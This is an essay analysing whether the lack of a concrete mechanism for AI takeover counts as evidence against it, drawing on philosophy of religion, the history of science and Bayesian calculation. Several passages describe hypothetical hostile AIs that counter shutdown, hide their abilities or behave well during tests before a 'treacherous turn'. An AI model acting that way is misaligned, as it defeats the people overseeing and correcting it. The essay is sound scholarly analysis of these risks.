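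Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone who could build it would have to hold back. The researchers doubt that either would happen. AI models' new abilities have often surprised their developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for. Hall reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him, though backing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

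The argument itself also has two problems. One of its checkpoints is people's ability to shut the AI down, but whether they would have that ability is the point in dispute. And its conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the threat by making the right decisions, which leaves open how likely they are to make them.

### What people could do and what they would do

MIRI's essay is largely about what it sees as optimists' mistake of treating something that *could* happen as something they should *expect* to happen. Hackers could decide not to attack a bank, but no security consultant would advise a bank to rely on that. Similarly, people could physically turn off a dangerous AI, or even the whole internet, but predicting that they will requires some reason to think enough of them would agree to do it in time.

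The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the American government considered honouring Thomas Edison after his death by cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The government scaled back the plan this far even though the country had the switches and the plan required no cooperation from abroad or belief in any threat.

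But a tribute to an inventor is a weak motive, as the essay admits, and people have acted much faster when frightened. On 11 September 2001 the American aviation authority ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and almost all of them were down within about three hours. That makes the essay's claim that a fast, large-scale response to a rogue AI is "realistically impossible" look too strong. However, conditions were unusually good for carrying out the order. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar, the attacks were on television, and one agency had clear authority. Grounding the planes did little harm compared with the danger, and the pilots wanted to obey.

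"Just unplug it" assumes that a hostile AI would do nothing to counter the attempt, either beforehand or afterwards. A general's plan to cut the enemy's supply lines may be excellent, but it doesn't guarantee victory, because the enemy can respond. Likewise, the option of unplugging an AI would show that takeover is impossible only if there were reason to think that no response could work. There may be such a reason for a weak system on a single machine with someone watching it. If the AI is more capable than its opponents, their failure to think of a response is not enough, because the AI may think of one they missed.

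## From "I cannot see how" to "there is no way"

Some people who cannot work out how an AI would take over conclude that it could not happen. This inference is called the argument from incredulity. Textbooks list it as a fallacy, but some inferences that look like it are good. For example, nobody can imagine a square with five corners, and it is right to conclude that none exists.

### Two ways of failing to imagine something

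In a 1993 paper, the philosopher Stephen Yablo distinguished failing to imagine a situation in which a claim is true from finding the claim inconceivable. The second is a stronger result, because it means that every situation the person can imagine is one in which the claim is false. A five-cornered square is inconceivable in this sense, since any five-cornered figure that comes to mind is plainly not a square. Many people regard the paper as a watershed in the study of how we know what is possible, according to *Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?"* (2021), an outline of it on a philosophy blog.

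Many claims fall in between. Yablo's example was Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and which nobody had proved or refuted when he wrote. Imagination doesn't settle the conjecture either way. Someone can easily picture a computer printing out a huge number and mathematicians agreeing that it is a counterexample, but this only pictures people *believing* that the conjecture is false, without anything that makes the number fail to be a sum of two primes.

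AI takeover is in much the same position for most people. A film in which robots patrol a ruined city leaves out the steps that doubters ask about, so being able to picture it is no evidence that those steps exist. Someone who cannot supply the steps has only failed to conceive of takeover in detail, which is different from finding it inconceivable.

*Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* (2005) describes an account on which finding something inconceivable means detecting a contradiction in it. Nobody has detected a contradiction in the idea of an AI takeover, but this test rules out very little. The paper's example of something conceivable is Al Gore winning the 2008 presidential election, in which he did not run. Even a cow jumping over the Moon involves no contradiction. People who doubt that software could take over the world mean that it could not do so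 given the laws of physics and the machines, armies and governments that exist, and imagination is a poor guide to whether that is true.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, had already named the mistake in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In a line that Good Books quotes, he defined "Philosophers' Syndrome" as "mistaking a failure of the imagination for an insight into necessity". He did not believe in AI takeover, though. In *The Singularity* (2015) he wrote that the idea had the earmarks of an urban legend, with "a certain scientific plausibility" and a punch line that makes people shudder. Dennett could refuse to call takeover impossible and still think that people repeat the idea because it makes a good story.

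### Elephants and fleas

Suppose two people look round an office equally carefully. One sees no elephant and concludes that there isn't one, and the other sees no flea and concludes that there isn't one. They have reasoned in the same way, but only the first is entitled to the conclusion, because an elephant would be hard to miss, while a flea could easily be in the carpet.

Philosophers call the step from "I see no such thing" to "there is no such thing" a no-see-um inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains, a no-see-um is a biting insect that is usually too small to see but can leave a nasty welt. The name comes from Stephen Wykstra, who had proposed a condition on such inferences in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, which uses the elephant as its example,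 puts the condition roughly like this:

Someone who sees no X is entitled to conclude that there is none only if they have good reason to think they would probably have noticed one.

By Wykstra's condition, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds for the flea but not for the elephant. Kraay (2007) endorses a similar test in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*.

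In *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, Perrine quotes and defends Wykstra's original wording, which refers to a person's faculties "and the use she has made of them". The answer can therefore depend on how she has searched. Someone who sets flea traps in the office for a week and catches nothing has a much better reason to think it has no fleas. But more effort helps only if the method can detect what is being looked for. *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully and announces that it has no viruses on it. Viruses are too small to see, so looking for longer would not help.

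The condition does not imply that there *is* a flea or a virus. Wykstra and Perrine also restrict it to strong evidence, the kind that could move somebody from complete indecision to firm belief, so seeing no X might still count a little against X. Wykstra had at first denied that the failure he was discussing counted as evidence at all. He later called those claims "reckless", according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*.

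Critics object that the condition would lead to scepticism about everything. Most people believe they are not brains in vats, receiving false experiences from a machine. But if they were, everything would look the same to them, so by Wykstra's condition the way things look cannot justify their belief. Wykstra answers that his condition concerns what one piece of evidence can support, not what a person may believe based on everything they know. Under this condition, someone can still think AI takeover is impossible, but they need a better reason than having failed to see how it could happen.

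### Would people see a mechanism if there were one?

Whether people could see how an AI might take over depends on the method. If the only way were to raise an army, they probably could, because generals and historians have studied that method for centuries. They could not if the AI used a software flaw that nobody had noticed. The details of an attempt would also depend on which machines, companies and officials the AI could reach, which nobody can know years beforehand.

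How much more capable the AI is than the people who searched also matters. Shermer's search of the pessimists' literature could find only what other people had already thought of. If the AI were about as clever as those people, their long failure to find a mechanism would be a fair test of whether it could find one. If it were far cleverer, they would be more like the doctor with the needle, and another year of their thinking might add little.

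The mechanisms people have considered may also be unlike the ones they haven't. Someone who has tested a hundred samples of copper and found that they all conduct electricity can fairly conclude that copper conducts, because one piece of copper is much like another. A character in a dialogue published by Internet Infidels uses copper this way to illustrate arguing from knowledge rather than ignorance. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk mostly critical of fears about AI, gives an example where the sample misleads. A person who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but that person's sample consisted of animals, and evolution had no direct route to the motorcycle. Schemes for taking over the world have so far come from human minds, and it is hard to know whether they are a representative sample, like the copper, or an unrepresentative one,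 like the animals.

All of this concerns foreseeing a mechanism, and noticing one in operation may be much easier. A householder who has no idea how a burglar would get in may still hear the window break. Similarly, Lee's argument that people would notice and stop anyone who tried to build an army in secret does not depend on anyone predicting the plan.

### Sceptical theists and the chess novice

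Wykstra developed his condition for a debate about God. William Rowe had described a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. He argued that, however hard we try, we can see no good that would justify an all-powerful and loving God in allowing this, so there is probably no such good, and therefore probably no God. Wykstra and others replied that if there were a God, we should not expect to see God's reasons. This position is called sceptical theism, though people can accept the sceptical part without believing in God.

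Defenders of skeptical theism often compare God to a parent whose reasons for allowing a painful injection are beyond a small child. They also compare God to a chess grandmaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a novice watching a grandmaster knows the grandmaster is trying to win, but may not see how a particular move helps. The Internet Encyclopedia calls it silly to reason that because I see no good reason for a master's move, there is none.

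People who worry about AI use chess in a similar way, and their version avoids one of the main objections to sceptical theism. Critics such as Rowe reply to the comparison with parents that a loving parent explains the pain to the child if possible, or at least offers comfort. They argue that a loving God would do the same, so God's silence is a reason for doubt. Nobody would expect a hostile AI to explain its plans, because it would have good reason to hide them.

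The AI version is weaker in another respect. If a perfect God exists and permits the fawn to suffer, then God must have a good reason, whether or not anyone can see it. But a hostile superintelligence could exist, and be cleverer than people, without there being a winning plan for it to find. Wykstra's condition explains why people might overlook such a plan, but believing that one exists requires a separate reason.

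### The cost of distrusting appearances

In 2015 the legal scholar John Danaher argued, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, that a well-known warning about AI had the same structure as sceptical theism, and perhaps the same drawbacks. The warning came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and concerned testing AI for safety, not how software could gain physical control. Critics of Bostrom had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed simulated environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom answered that a clever enough unfriendly AI would behave well during the trials and turn on people once it was too strong to stop. He called this the "treacherous turn".

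Danaher points out that in both debates, one side infers how things are from how they seem. It concludes that suffering is pointless because it seems pointless, or that an AI is harmless because it seems harmless. The other side objects that human minds are limited and that a superior mind may have plans we cannot follow. Danaher also notes some differences. God is supposed to be perfectly intelligent and powerful, and to have created everything, while a superintelligence would be neither perfect nor the creator of the world. Sceptical theists also explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

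Critics of sceptical theism argue that, taken seriously, it seems to paralyse moral judgement. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Obviously they should help. But a person who thinks that any suffering may serve some hidden good cannot rule out that a rescue would prevent that good. Defenders of the view dispute this, and Danaher takes no side.

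Danaher thinks the idea of a treacherous turn would cause narrower problems, because belief in God affects how a person sees almost everything, while belief in a possible superintelligence mainly affects how they deal with AI. Within that area, though, the problems could be severe. If an AI could hide its real abilities, a dangerous one might already exist. His examples of AIs that might be "merely biding their time" were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that had won a television quiz.

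Danaher says one can argue from here in opposite directions. One can drop or revise the idea because its consequences are so absurd. No number of sunrises strictly proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet everyone sensibly relies on it, and perhaps people should rely on repeated safety tests in the same way. Or one can accept the consequences, in which case the danger is worse than Bostrom suggests and people should shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between the two, but he complains of an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, by which he means that people seem to give a scenario great weight just because it is barely possible.

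Few people in the field now find his examples absurd, and researchers test AI models for signs that they are hiding abilities or behaving better because they detect that they are being tested. The comparison with sunrise was always a little unfair, since the sun cannot change its behavior when it is observed. But his complaint about standards also applies to the missing mechanism. If every failure to find a mechanism is taken to show only how limited people are, it is fair to ask what could count against the claim that there is one.

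### Can the reply protect any claim at all?

Danaher did not say that it could, but other critics of sceptical theism come close. The Internet Encyclopedia reports the objection that everyone knows crows are black, yet a sceptic could answer that there may be purple crows that we have no way of knowing about, so never having seen one is no evidence against them. If that is a good answer, we can claim to know hardly any generalisations.

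*Chess and Antirealism* applies the same kind of reasoning, in earnest, to scientific theories. The best human players would lose to the best chess programs, and the paper infers that there is good reason to think these players do not understand how to make winning moves. From this it infers that there is good reason to think the best human theories about unobservable things are wrong. But a player who loses to a program may still understand a great deal about chess, and physicists test their theories by experiment, not by competing against a superior opponent.

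Suppose a sceptic examines ten routes to AI takeover and finds a fatal problem in each. The believer replies that a superintelligence would use an eleventh, which neither of them can imagine. The believer could give the same reply after a thousand routes, so the claim seems unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Worse, the reply supports happier claims just as well. A superintelligence on humanity's side might have unimaginable ways of protecting people, and Aaronson could complete the story in which the AI saves the world as easily as the one in which it kills everyone.

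Part of the answer is that Wykstra's condition still allows some failures to see something to count as evidence that it isn't there. Purple crows would be as easy to see as black ones, and birdwatchers have looked at many crows in many places, so somebody would probably have noticed a purple one. The condition also explains when such confidence is misplaced. Europeans thought all swans were white until Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in 1697, because nobody in Europe had looked there. Researchers routinely ask whether they would have seen a thing if it existed. Wykstra and Perrine mention a man who was troubled that no writer of the time outside the New Testament confirmed the life of Jesus. The scholar F. F. Bruce asked him in which writers of the first fifty years he would expect to find such confirmation.

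More importantly, the believer's evidence is supposed to be the AI's skill, not human ignorance. Similarly, someone might believe there is a flea on the carpet because a dog with fleas slept there, not because they cannot see one. People can measure an AI's skill by setting it tasks that matter for gaining control, such as breaking into computers, making money or persuading strangers, and comparing its results with those of human experts. If more capable systems did no better at these tasks than weaker ones, or if they won only by methods that the losers had foreseen, the claim would lose much of its support. An unforeseen plan could also help the AI's opponents, but the claim assumes that the hostile AI is more capable than they are, so it should find more such plans.

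The claim also does not have to cover everything. Known physics limits what any intelligence can do. A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light or run its computers without energy. Someone who said that it would find a way to do these things would be protecting the claim from all evidence, as the objection alleges. A believer can avoid this by saying in advance what the AI is supposed to be able to do, with what resources and against whom.

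A weakness of this reply is that people have measured AI's skill at many tasks but not at taking over the world, and success at the individual tasks may not carry over to the whole. The believer's claim is open to evidence, but some of the evidence that would matter most is unavailable.

### Continental drift

Scientists have also had to decide whether to believe in something without knowing how it could happen. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and then moved apart. He had a good deal of evidence. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of the same small freshwater reptile have been found on both sides of the Atlantic. Ancient glaciers had left marks in places that are now hot.

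Wegener lacked a force that could push a continent through solid rock. He suggested a slight push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Many geologists, especially in America, rejected the theory, and the missing mechanism was one of their main objections. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that this objection mattered less than people usually suppose, since geologists had accepted other things, such as ice ages, before they could explain them.

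Jeffreys was right that the two forces could not move continents, but he was wrong to conclude that nothing could. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that heat inside the Earth might make the rock beneath the continents flow very slowly and carry them along. He persuaded few people at the time. In the 1960s, magnetic measurements of the ocean floor showed that new floor was forming along mid-ocean ridges and spreading outwards, and most geologists soon changed their minds. They still disagree about how much each driving force contributes to the movement.

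In the 1920s geologists knew little about the deep interior of the Earth and had hardly explored the ocean floor. If a suitable force had existed there, they would probably not have known about it, so by Wykstra's condition their failure to think of one was poor evidence that there was none. Similarly, showing that one takeover scenario would fail may be a good argument against that scenario, as Jeffreys's was against Wegener's forces, without being an argument against scenarios that nobody has written.

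The comparison gives believers in AI takeover only limited support. Wegener could do without a mechanism because the drift had already happened and left traces, such as fossils, that people could examine without understanding the cause. AI takeover has not happened, so it has left no such evidence. Drift is also a famous case because the theory turned out to be true. Dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a forked stick, also lacked a mechanism, and in controlled tests they have generally done no better than chance.

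### Perpetual motion

For many centuries inventors tried to build a wheel that would turn for ever and do useful work without fuel. A popular design has weights on hinged arms around the rim. On one side the arms swing outwards, so each weight hangs further from the centre and has more leverage, and it seems that this side must always go down. But that side has fewer weights at any moment, which cancels the advantage. If somebody pushes the wheel, it turns until friction stops it.

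Inventors of perpetual motion machines answered each failure with a more complicated design, and the mistake could be hard to find. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining such machines. Physicists in the next century justified that decision by showing that energy cannot come from nothing, so no machine can give out more energy than it takes in, however its weights are arranged. A patent examiner can therefore be sure that a design for one has a flaw, even without finding it.

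Here "there is no way" is a sound conclusion, because the law covers even designs that nobody has thought of, including any that a superintelligence might think of. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a failure of imagination, and the examiner can reject the argument that a cleverer inventor might succeed.

Someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible would be in the examiner's position if they could name a law of this kind, but no known law rules takeover out. People have seized countries, built factories, broken into computers and talked others into obeying them, so all of these are physically possible, and no law of physics restricts them to creatures with brains. Physics does rule out some mechanisms and slow down others, since factories take time to build and need materials and power. Lee's argument that AI depends on human workers is also a positive reason, and it covers many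 mechanisms at once. But unlike the conservation of energy, it describes present conditions, which better robots could change.

### A parody about Hitler

Some people have looked for the missing law in computer science. Computational complexity theory studies how much work it takes to solve different kinds of problem. For the problems it classes as NP-hard, nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer in a reasonable time once the problem is large. A standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every town on a long list. Real-world planning is full of such problems, and a faster or cleverer computer soon runs into them too. On this view, complexity limits how much intelligence can achieve, so an AI could not take over the world.

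Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, answers with a parody in which someone argues that Hitler could not have taken over the world because supplying an army in North America would have required solving NP-hard problems efficiently. Turner expects readers to see immediately that the argument is bad. An army needs a supply route that gets enough food and fuel to its soldiers in time, not the best possible route. American planners faced the same kind of problem when they supplied armies across the Atlantic, and they managed it without a mathematical breakthrough.

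The parody works because it applies the argument to a case where people already know the conclusion is false. If the same reasoning would show that human armies cannot cross oceans, it cannot be trusted to show what an AI cannot do. Complexity theory still matters for narrower questions. For example, it gives reasons to think that even a superintelligence could not break a well-designed code by trying every key.

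The parody is much weaker as evidence that an AI could succeed. Turner adds that human beings "have come close to taking over the world" and that in 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win. But Germany never came close to invading North America, and Hitler had a large industrial state behind him. His career is more useful as an example of a missing mechanism, because in 1919 he was an unknown soldier and nobody could have described the steps by which he would come to control most of Europe. Nobody could have described such steps for the other soldiers either, and almost none of them came to rule anything.

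## How much a missing mechanism counts as evidence

Under Wykstra's condition, a failed search supports a firm conclusion only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Many searches that don't meet this condition should still change a person's mind a little, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much.

Suppose a woman who has lost her keys thinks they are equally likely to be in the kitchen or the car. She searches the kitchen carefully enough to find them 80% of the time if they are there. Over 200 such mornings, the keys would be in the kitchen on about 100, and she would find them on 80 of those and miss them on 20. On the other 100 mornings she would find nothing, because the keys are in the car. Her search would therefore fail on 120 mornings, and on 20 of those the keys would be in the kitchen. So if she doesn't find them,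 she should lower her estimate of the chance that they are in the kitchen from 50% to 20 in 120, or about 17%.

Bayes' rule puts the same count in general form. Let S be the claim that a mechanism exists that the AI would find, where the AI is hostile and more capable than its opponents. Let N be the observation that people searched and described no mechanism that convinces. P(S), the prior, is how probable S seemed before anyone took N into account. P(N|S) is how probable N is if S is true, and P(S|N) is how probable S is once N is known. Then:

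P(S|N) = P(N|S) × P(S) / P(N)

P(N) = P(N|S) × P(S) + P(N|not-S) × P(not-S)

The second line adds up the two ways N could happen: there is a mechanism and people missed it, or there is none.

N is evidence against S if P(S|N) is lower than P(S). By the first line, this happens exactly when P(N|S) is lower than P(N). P(N) is a weighted average of P(N|S) and P(N|not-S), so unless someone was already certain about S, P(N|S) is below P(N) exactly when it is below P(N|not-S). A missing mechanism therefore counts against S exactly when people are more likely to find no mechanism if none exists than if one does.

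### Three cases

For illustration, we use a prior of 50% and assume that N is certain if S is false, because nobody can describe a working mechanism if there isn't one.

- If people would miss an existing mechanism 95% of the time, belief in S falls to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%.
- If they would miss it 20% of the time, belief falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, as with the keys.
- If they checked every possibility and could not have missed it, belief falls to zero.

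The result also depends on the prior:

| Belief in S beforehand | People would miss it 95% of the time | People would miss it 20% of the time | People could not miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 64% | 0% |

Two people can therefore agree about how good the search was and still reach probabilities of 1% and 64%. People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who settled on 50% knowing that nobody had a convincing mechanism has already taken N into account and should not lower the figure again.

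The assumption that N is certain if S is false is too simple, because people sometimes find a flawed plan convincing. But if flawed plans are equally likely to convince people whether or not a real mechanism exists, P(N|S) and P(N|not-S) shrink in the same proportion. The answers then stay the same, because N affects them only through the likelihood ratio, P(N|S) divided by P(N|not-S). N also depends on who is judging. Some readers find published scenarios convincing, and the calculation applies only to those who don't.

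### How likely people were to miss it

In a rough model, people miss a mechanism unless they think of it and recognise that it would work. If they had a 10% chance of thinking of it and a 50% chance of then recognising that it would work, they would miss it 95% of the time. If they were certain to think of it and had an 80% chance of recognising that it would work, they would miss it 20% of the time. People are more likely to think of a mechanism if they search more, and less likely if there are more possibilities to search. Both chances are lower if the AI is much cleverer than people, since it might use ideas that would never occur to them or that they would dismiss.

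Noughts and crosses is small enough to search exhaustively. A simple program can check all 255,168 possible games and confirm that no player, not even a superintelligence, can force a win against correct play. Nobody can list everything an AI might do in the world, so the third case applies at most to small parts of the problem.

Repeated searches provide stronger evidence if they are independent. If ten groups each had an independent 95% chance of missing the mechanism, the chance that all ten missed it would be about 60%, and belief in S would fall from 50% to 37%. The result is the same if one group searches and there are ten mechanisms to find, so N is stronger evidence against the claim that there are many ways to take over than against the claim that there is one obscure way. But if all the groups missed the mechanism for the same reason, such as that no human would think of it, the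 searches after the first would add almost no evidence.

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in physics, where scientists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test because nobody has found another that fits the data after years of trying. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that, under fairly weak assumptions, failure to find an alternative supports the theory. But whether scientists find one depends on how many exist, how hard the problem is, how clever the scientists are and what resources they have. Failure is therefore evidence both that few or no alternatives exist and that the problem is too hard for present-day science. Dawid and colleagues warn that it may support the second conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory.

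Failing to find a mechanism is evidence both that none exists and that the problem is hard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism exists and a 50% chance that the problem is hard. If it is hard, people would miss an existing mechanism 95% of the time. If it is easy, they would miss it 20% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that there is no mechanism rises from 50% to about 63%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 62%. Doubters tend to notice the first change and believers the second, but anyone who starts from these figures should accept both.

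### "No evidence at all" is too strong

People who think takeover likely sometimes reply that a missing mechanism is no evidence whatever, because nobody should expect to foresee what a superintelligence would do. That would be right only if N were exactly as probable under S as under not-S. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), Yudkowsky derives a general rule that shows why this is hard to maintain. The average of the beliefs a person might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal what they believe beforehand:

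P(S) = P(S|N) × P(N) + P(S|not-N) × P(not-N)

If finding a convincing mechanism would raise belief in S, then failing to find one must lower it, though not necessarily by as much. In the first of the three cases, the search had a one-in-40 chance of succeeding and raising belief in S from 50% to 100%, and a 39-in-40 chance of failing and lowering it to 49%. The drop is much smaller than the rise because failure was much more likely, and the two changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

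A believer could deny that a missing mechanism is evidence against S by holding that no mechanism people described, however convincing, would make S more probable. That is consistent, but then they could not offer scenarios as a reason to worry. Anyone who thinks a good scenario should alarm sceptics has to accept that the lack of one should reassure them, at least slightly.

A fossil example shows more clearly how slight the reassurance can be. Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, considers an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so finding none must count against it. The statisticians' slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally. Sober suggests it means that such evidence is often very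 weak. If an expedition had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of an animal that did exist, finding nothing would lower a 50% belief in the animal to 49.7%. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly call the arguments from ignorance that textbooks list as fallacies "not unsound but simply weak".

However, nobody knows the 1% figure. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, Strevens (2008) points out that it depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, whether their bones fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Palaeontologists may agree that finding no fossils is evidence against the animal's existence but disagree about how strong that evidence is. Strevens thinks the agreement is worthless unless they also agree to some extent on the strength, because nobody can tell whether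 the animal never existed or "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

The chance that people would miss a takeover mechanism is at least as uncertain. A believer who puts it at 95% and a doubter who puts it at 20% can both reason correctly and end up at 49% and 17%. N is still some evidence against takeover, so it is wrong to call it worthless or to count it as evidence *for* takeover. People can also narrow the range by checking how similar searches have turned out. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) recommends this for untested theories. If earlier theories without known rivals tended to succeed, a new one deserves more trust. For takeover, the equivalent is to check how often a more capable searcher has found a way to do something after experts had found none.

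### Why silence does not support takeover

Some believers make the opposite mistake of treating a missing mechanism as confirmation of their claim. If a superintelligence were going to win by means that people cannot foresee, nobody would be able to describe the mechanism, but the same would be true if there were no mechanism.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, another essay by Yudkowsky (2007), discusses Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans in February 1942. Warren was then a senior official in California and later became Chief Justice of the United States. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were planning a coordinated attack. The government later interned about 120,000 people. Even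 if saboteurs would probably have waited, people who were not saboteurs were still more likely to commit no sabotage, so the lack of it should have lowered Warren's suspicion.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an older case. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a woman's bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches pretend to be virtuous. A believer in AI takeover reasons the same way if they count a convincing scenario as proof that takeover is possible and the lack of one as proof of how far beyond us the AI would be.

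Warren's argument may be tempting because it is close to a sound one. N can support the existence of an *obscure* mechanism. In the example with hard and easy problems, the chance that there is a mechanism that is hard to find starts at 25% and rises to about 30% after the failed search, because the chance of an easily found one drops from 25% to about 6%. But the chance that there is any mechanism at all still falls, from 50% to 37%.

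People who had thought of a mechanism might keep quiet for fear that somebody would use it. Their silence would make N more likely if S were true, and so weaken N as evidence against S. But as long as N is certain when S is false, N cannot be more likely when S is true. The silence could therefore at most make N no evidence either way, and a believer would still need other grounds for S.

### Cowen's demand for a model

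Some doubters think believers have not yet given a reason to start calculating. In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, repeatedly asked believers for a formal model.

Cowen made one of these requests to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans and put the chance of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen said he could not understand why Hendrycks thought the argument so strong. Evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and Cowen wanted a model of Hendrycks's argument to include two things. The first was that people would copy and recommend the AIs that pleased them, at least early on, so AIs would evolve to please people. The second was that people could offer AIs contracts that rewarded good work, as employers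 do with staff. Cowen also asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces a figure like 80%.

Cowen was blunter on the podcast EconTalk that May. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that in some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He said that people who feared COVID or climate change had models that others could inspect and test against data, and he invited those who feared AI to "join the discourse of science" too.

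One reader of the post mentioned a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the danger into steps and multiplies their probabilities. This is a model of a kind, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements, and there are no past takeovers to test them on. Another reader thought any mathematical model would be "pretense of knowledge" while so little was known about the technology. A third had built a small simulation in which AI systems at first became safer, then rapidly less safe once they could deceive people better than people could supervise them. This reader said Cowen had called the simulation cool but not actual evidence.

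Ely and Szentes soon supplied something closer to what Cowen wanted. Their paper, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), models an economy in which competing firms use AI to make goods and more AI. Some machines steer production towards making more machines like themselves. Unless people can monitor the machines perfectly, the ones that do this destabilise any efficient arrangement, and in the only stable outcome human consumption falls to catastrophic levels. Cowen wrote about an early version in October 2023, in a Marginal Revolution post also titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested changes that might soften the result, such as letting costs rise as the machines multiply. The draft let people respond to bad machines only by destroying those they detected, and he suggested also letting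 people offer machines contracts.

The model lets people argue about particular assumptions, which was Cowen's point. But Ely and Szentes start from an economy where AI already does the producing, so they do not explain how software would get control of factories. The model therefore gives a reader who doubts that step no more reason to believe S.

By Bayes' rule, the lack of a model of AI risk in early 2023 would have been strong evidence against the danger only if a real danger would have led someone to write one by then. Epidemiologists and climate scientists had spent decades on their models, with plenty of data, while few economists had tried to model AI risk at all. Ely and Szentes had a draft within six months of Cowen's appeal, which suggests that the model had been missing more for lack of effort than because of anything about AI.

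### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Before he asked for models, Cowen made another argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He concluded that the right response to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so the longer people argue about AI, the more pessimistic they become.

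Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, not knowing what was going to happen wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument. First, Cowen may mean that new inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, so this one probably won't. Alexander answers that one could equally say that more intelligent human species have always replaced their predecessors. That comparison is shaky, since a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it, but he is right that somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other. Second, extinction could be only one of a hundred possible futures,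 and so have a 1% chance. But listing more futures would then lower the estimate further, and there is no reason to suppose that all of them are equally likely. Third, Cowen might mean that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

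But Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better. He writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Under that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%. At most one of these can be true, so their chances can't add up to 150%. Alexander did not use this rule for his own 33% estimate of extinction, which he says he reached by thinking about the question for a long time.

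For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen had also called recent progress in AI unpredictable, though some of the people now worried about AI had predicted that progress correctly. Their record is a reason to take seriously their views on what AI will be able to do, but it is weaker evidence that they can foresee the outcome of a conflict between such an AI and an army.

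A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the argument over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until convinced otherwise, and the other assumes there is danger until someone shows that AI is safe. Under Bayes' rule, each side has to start with a prior short of certainty, defend it, and update it on the evidence.

### Believing and acting

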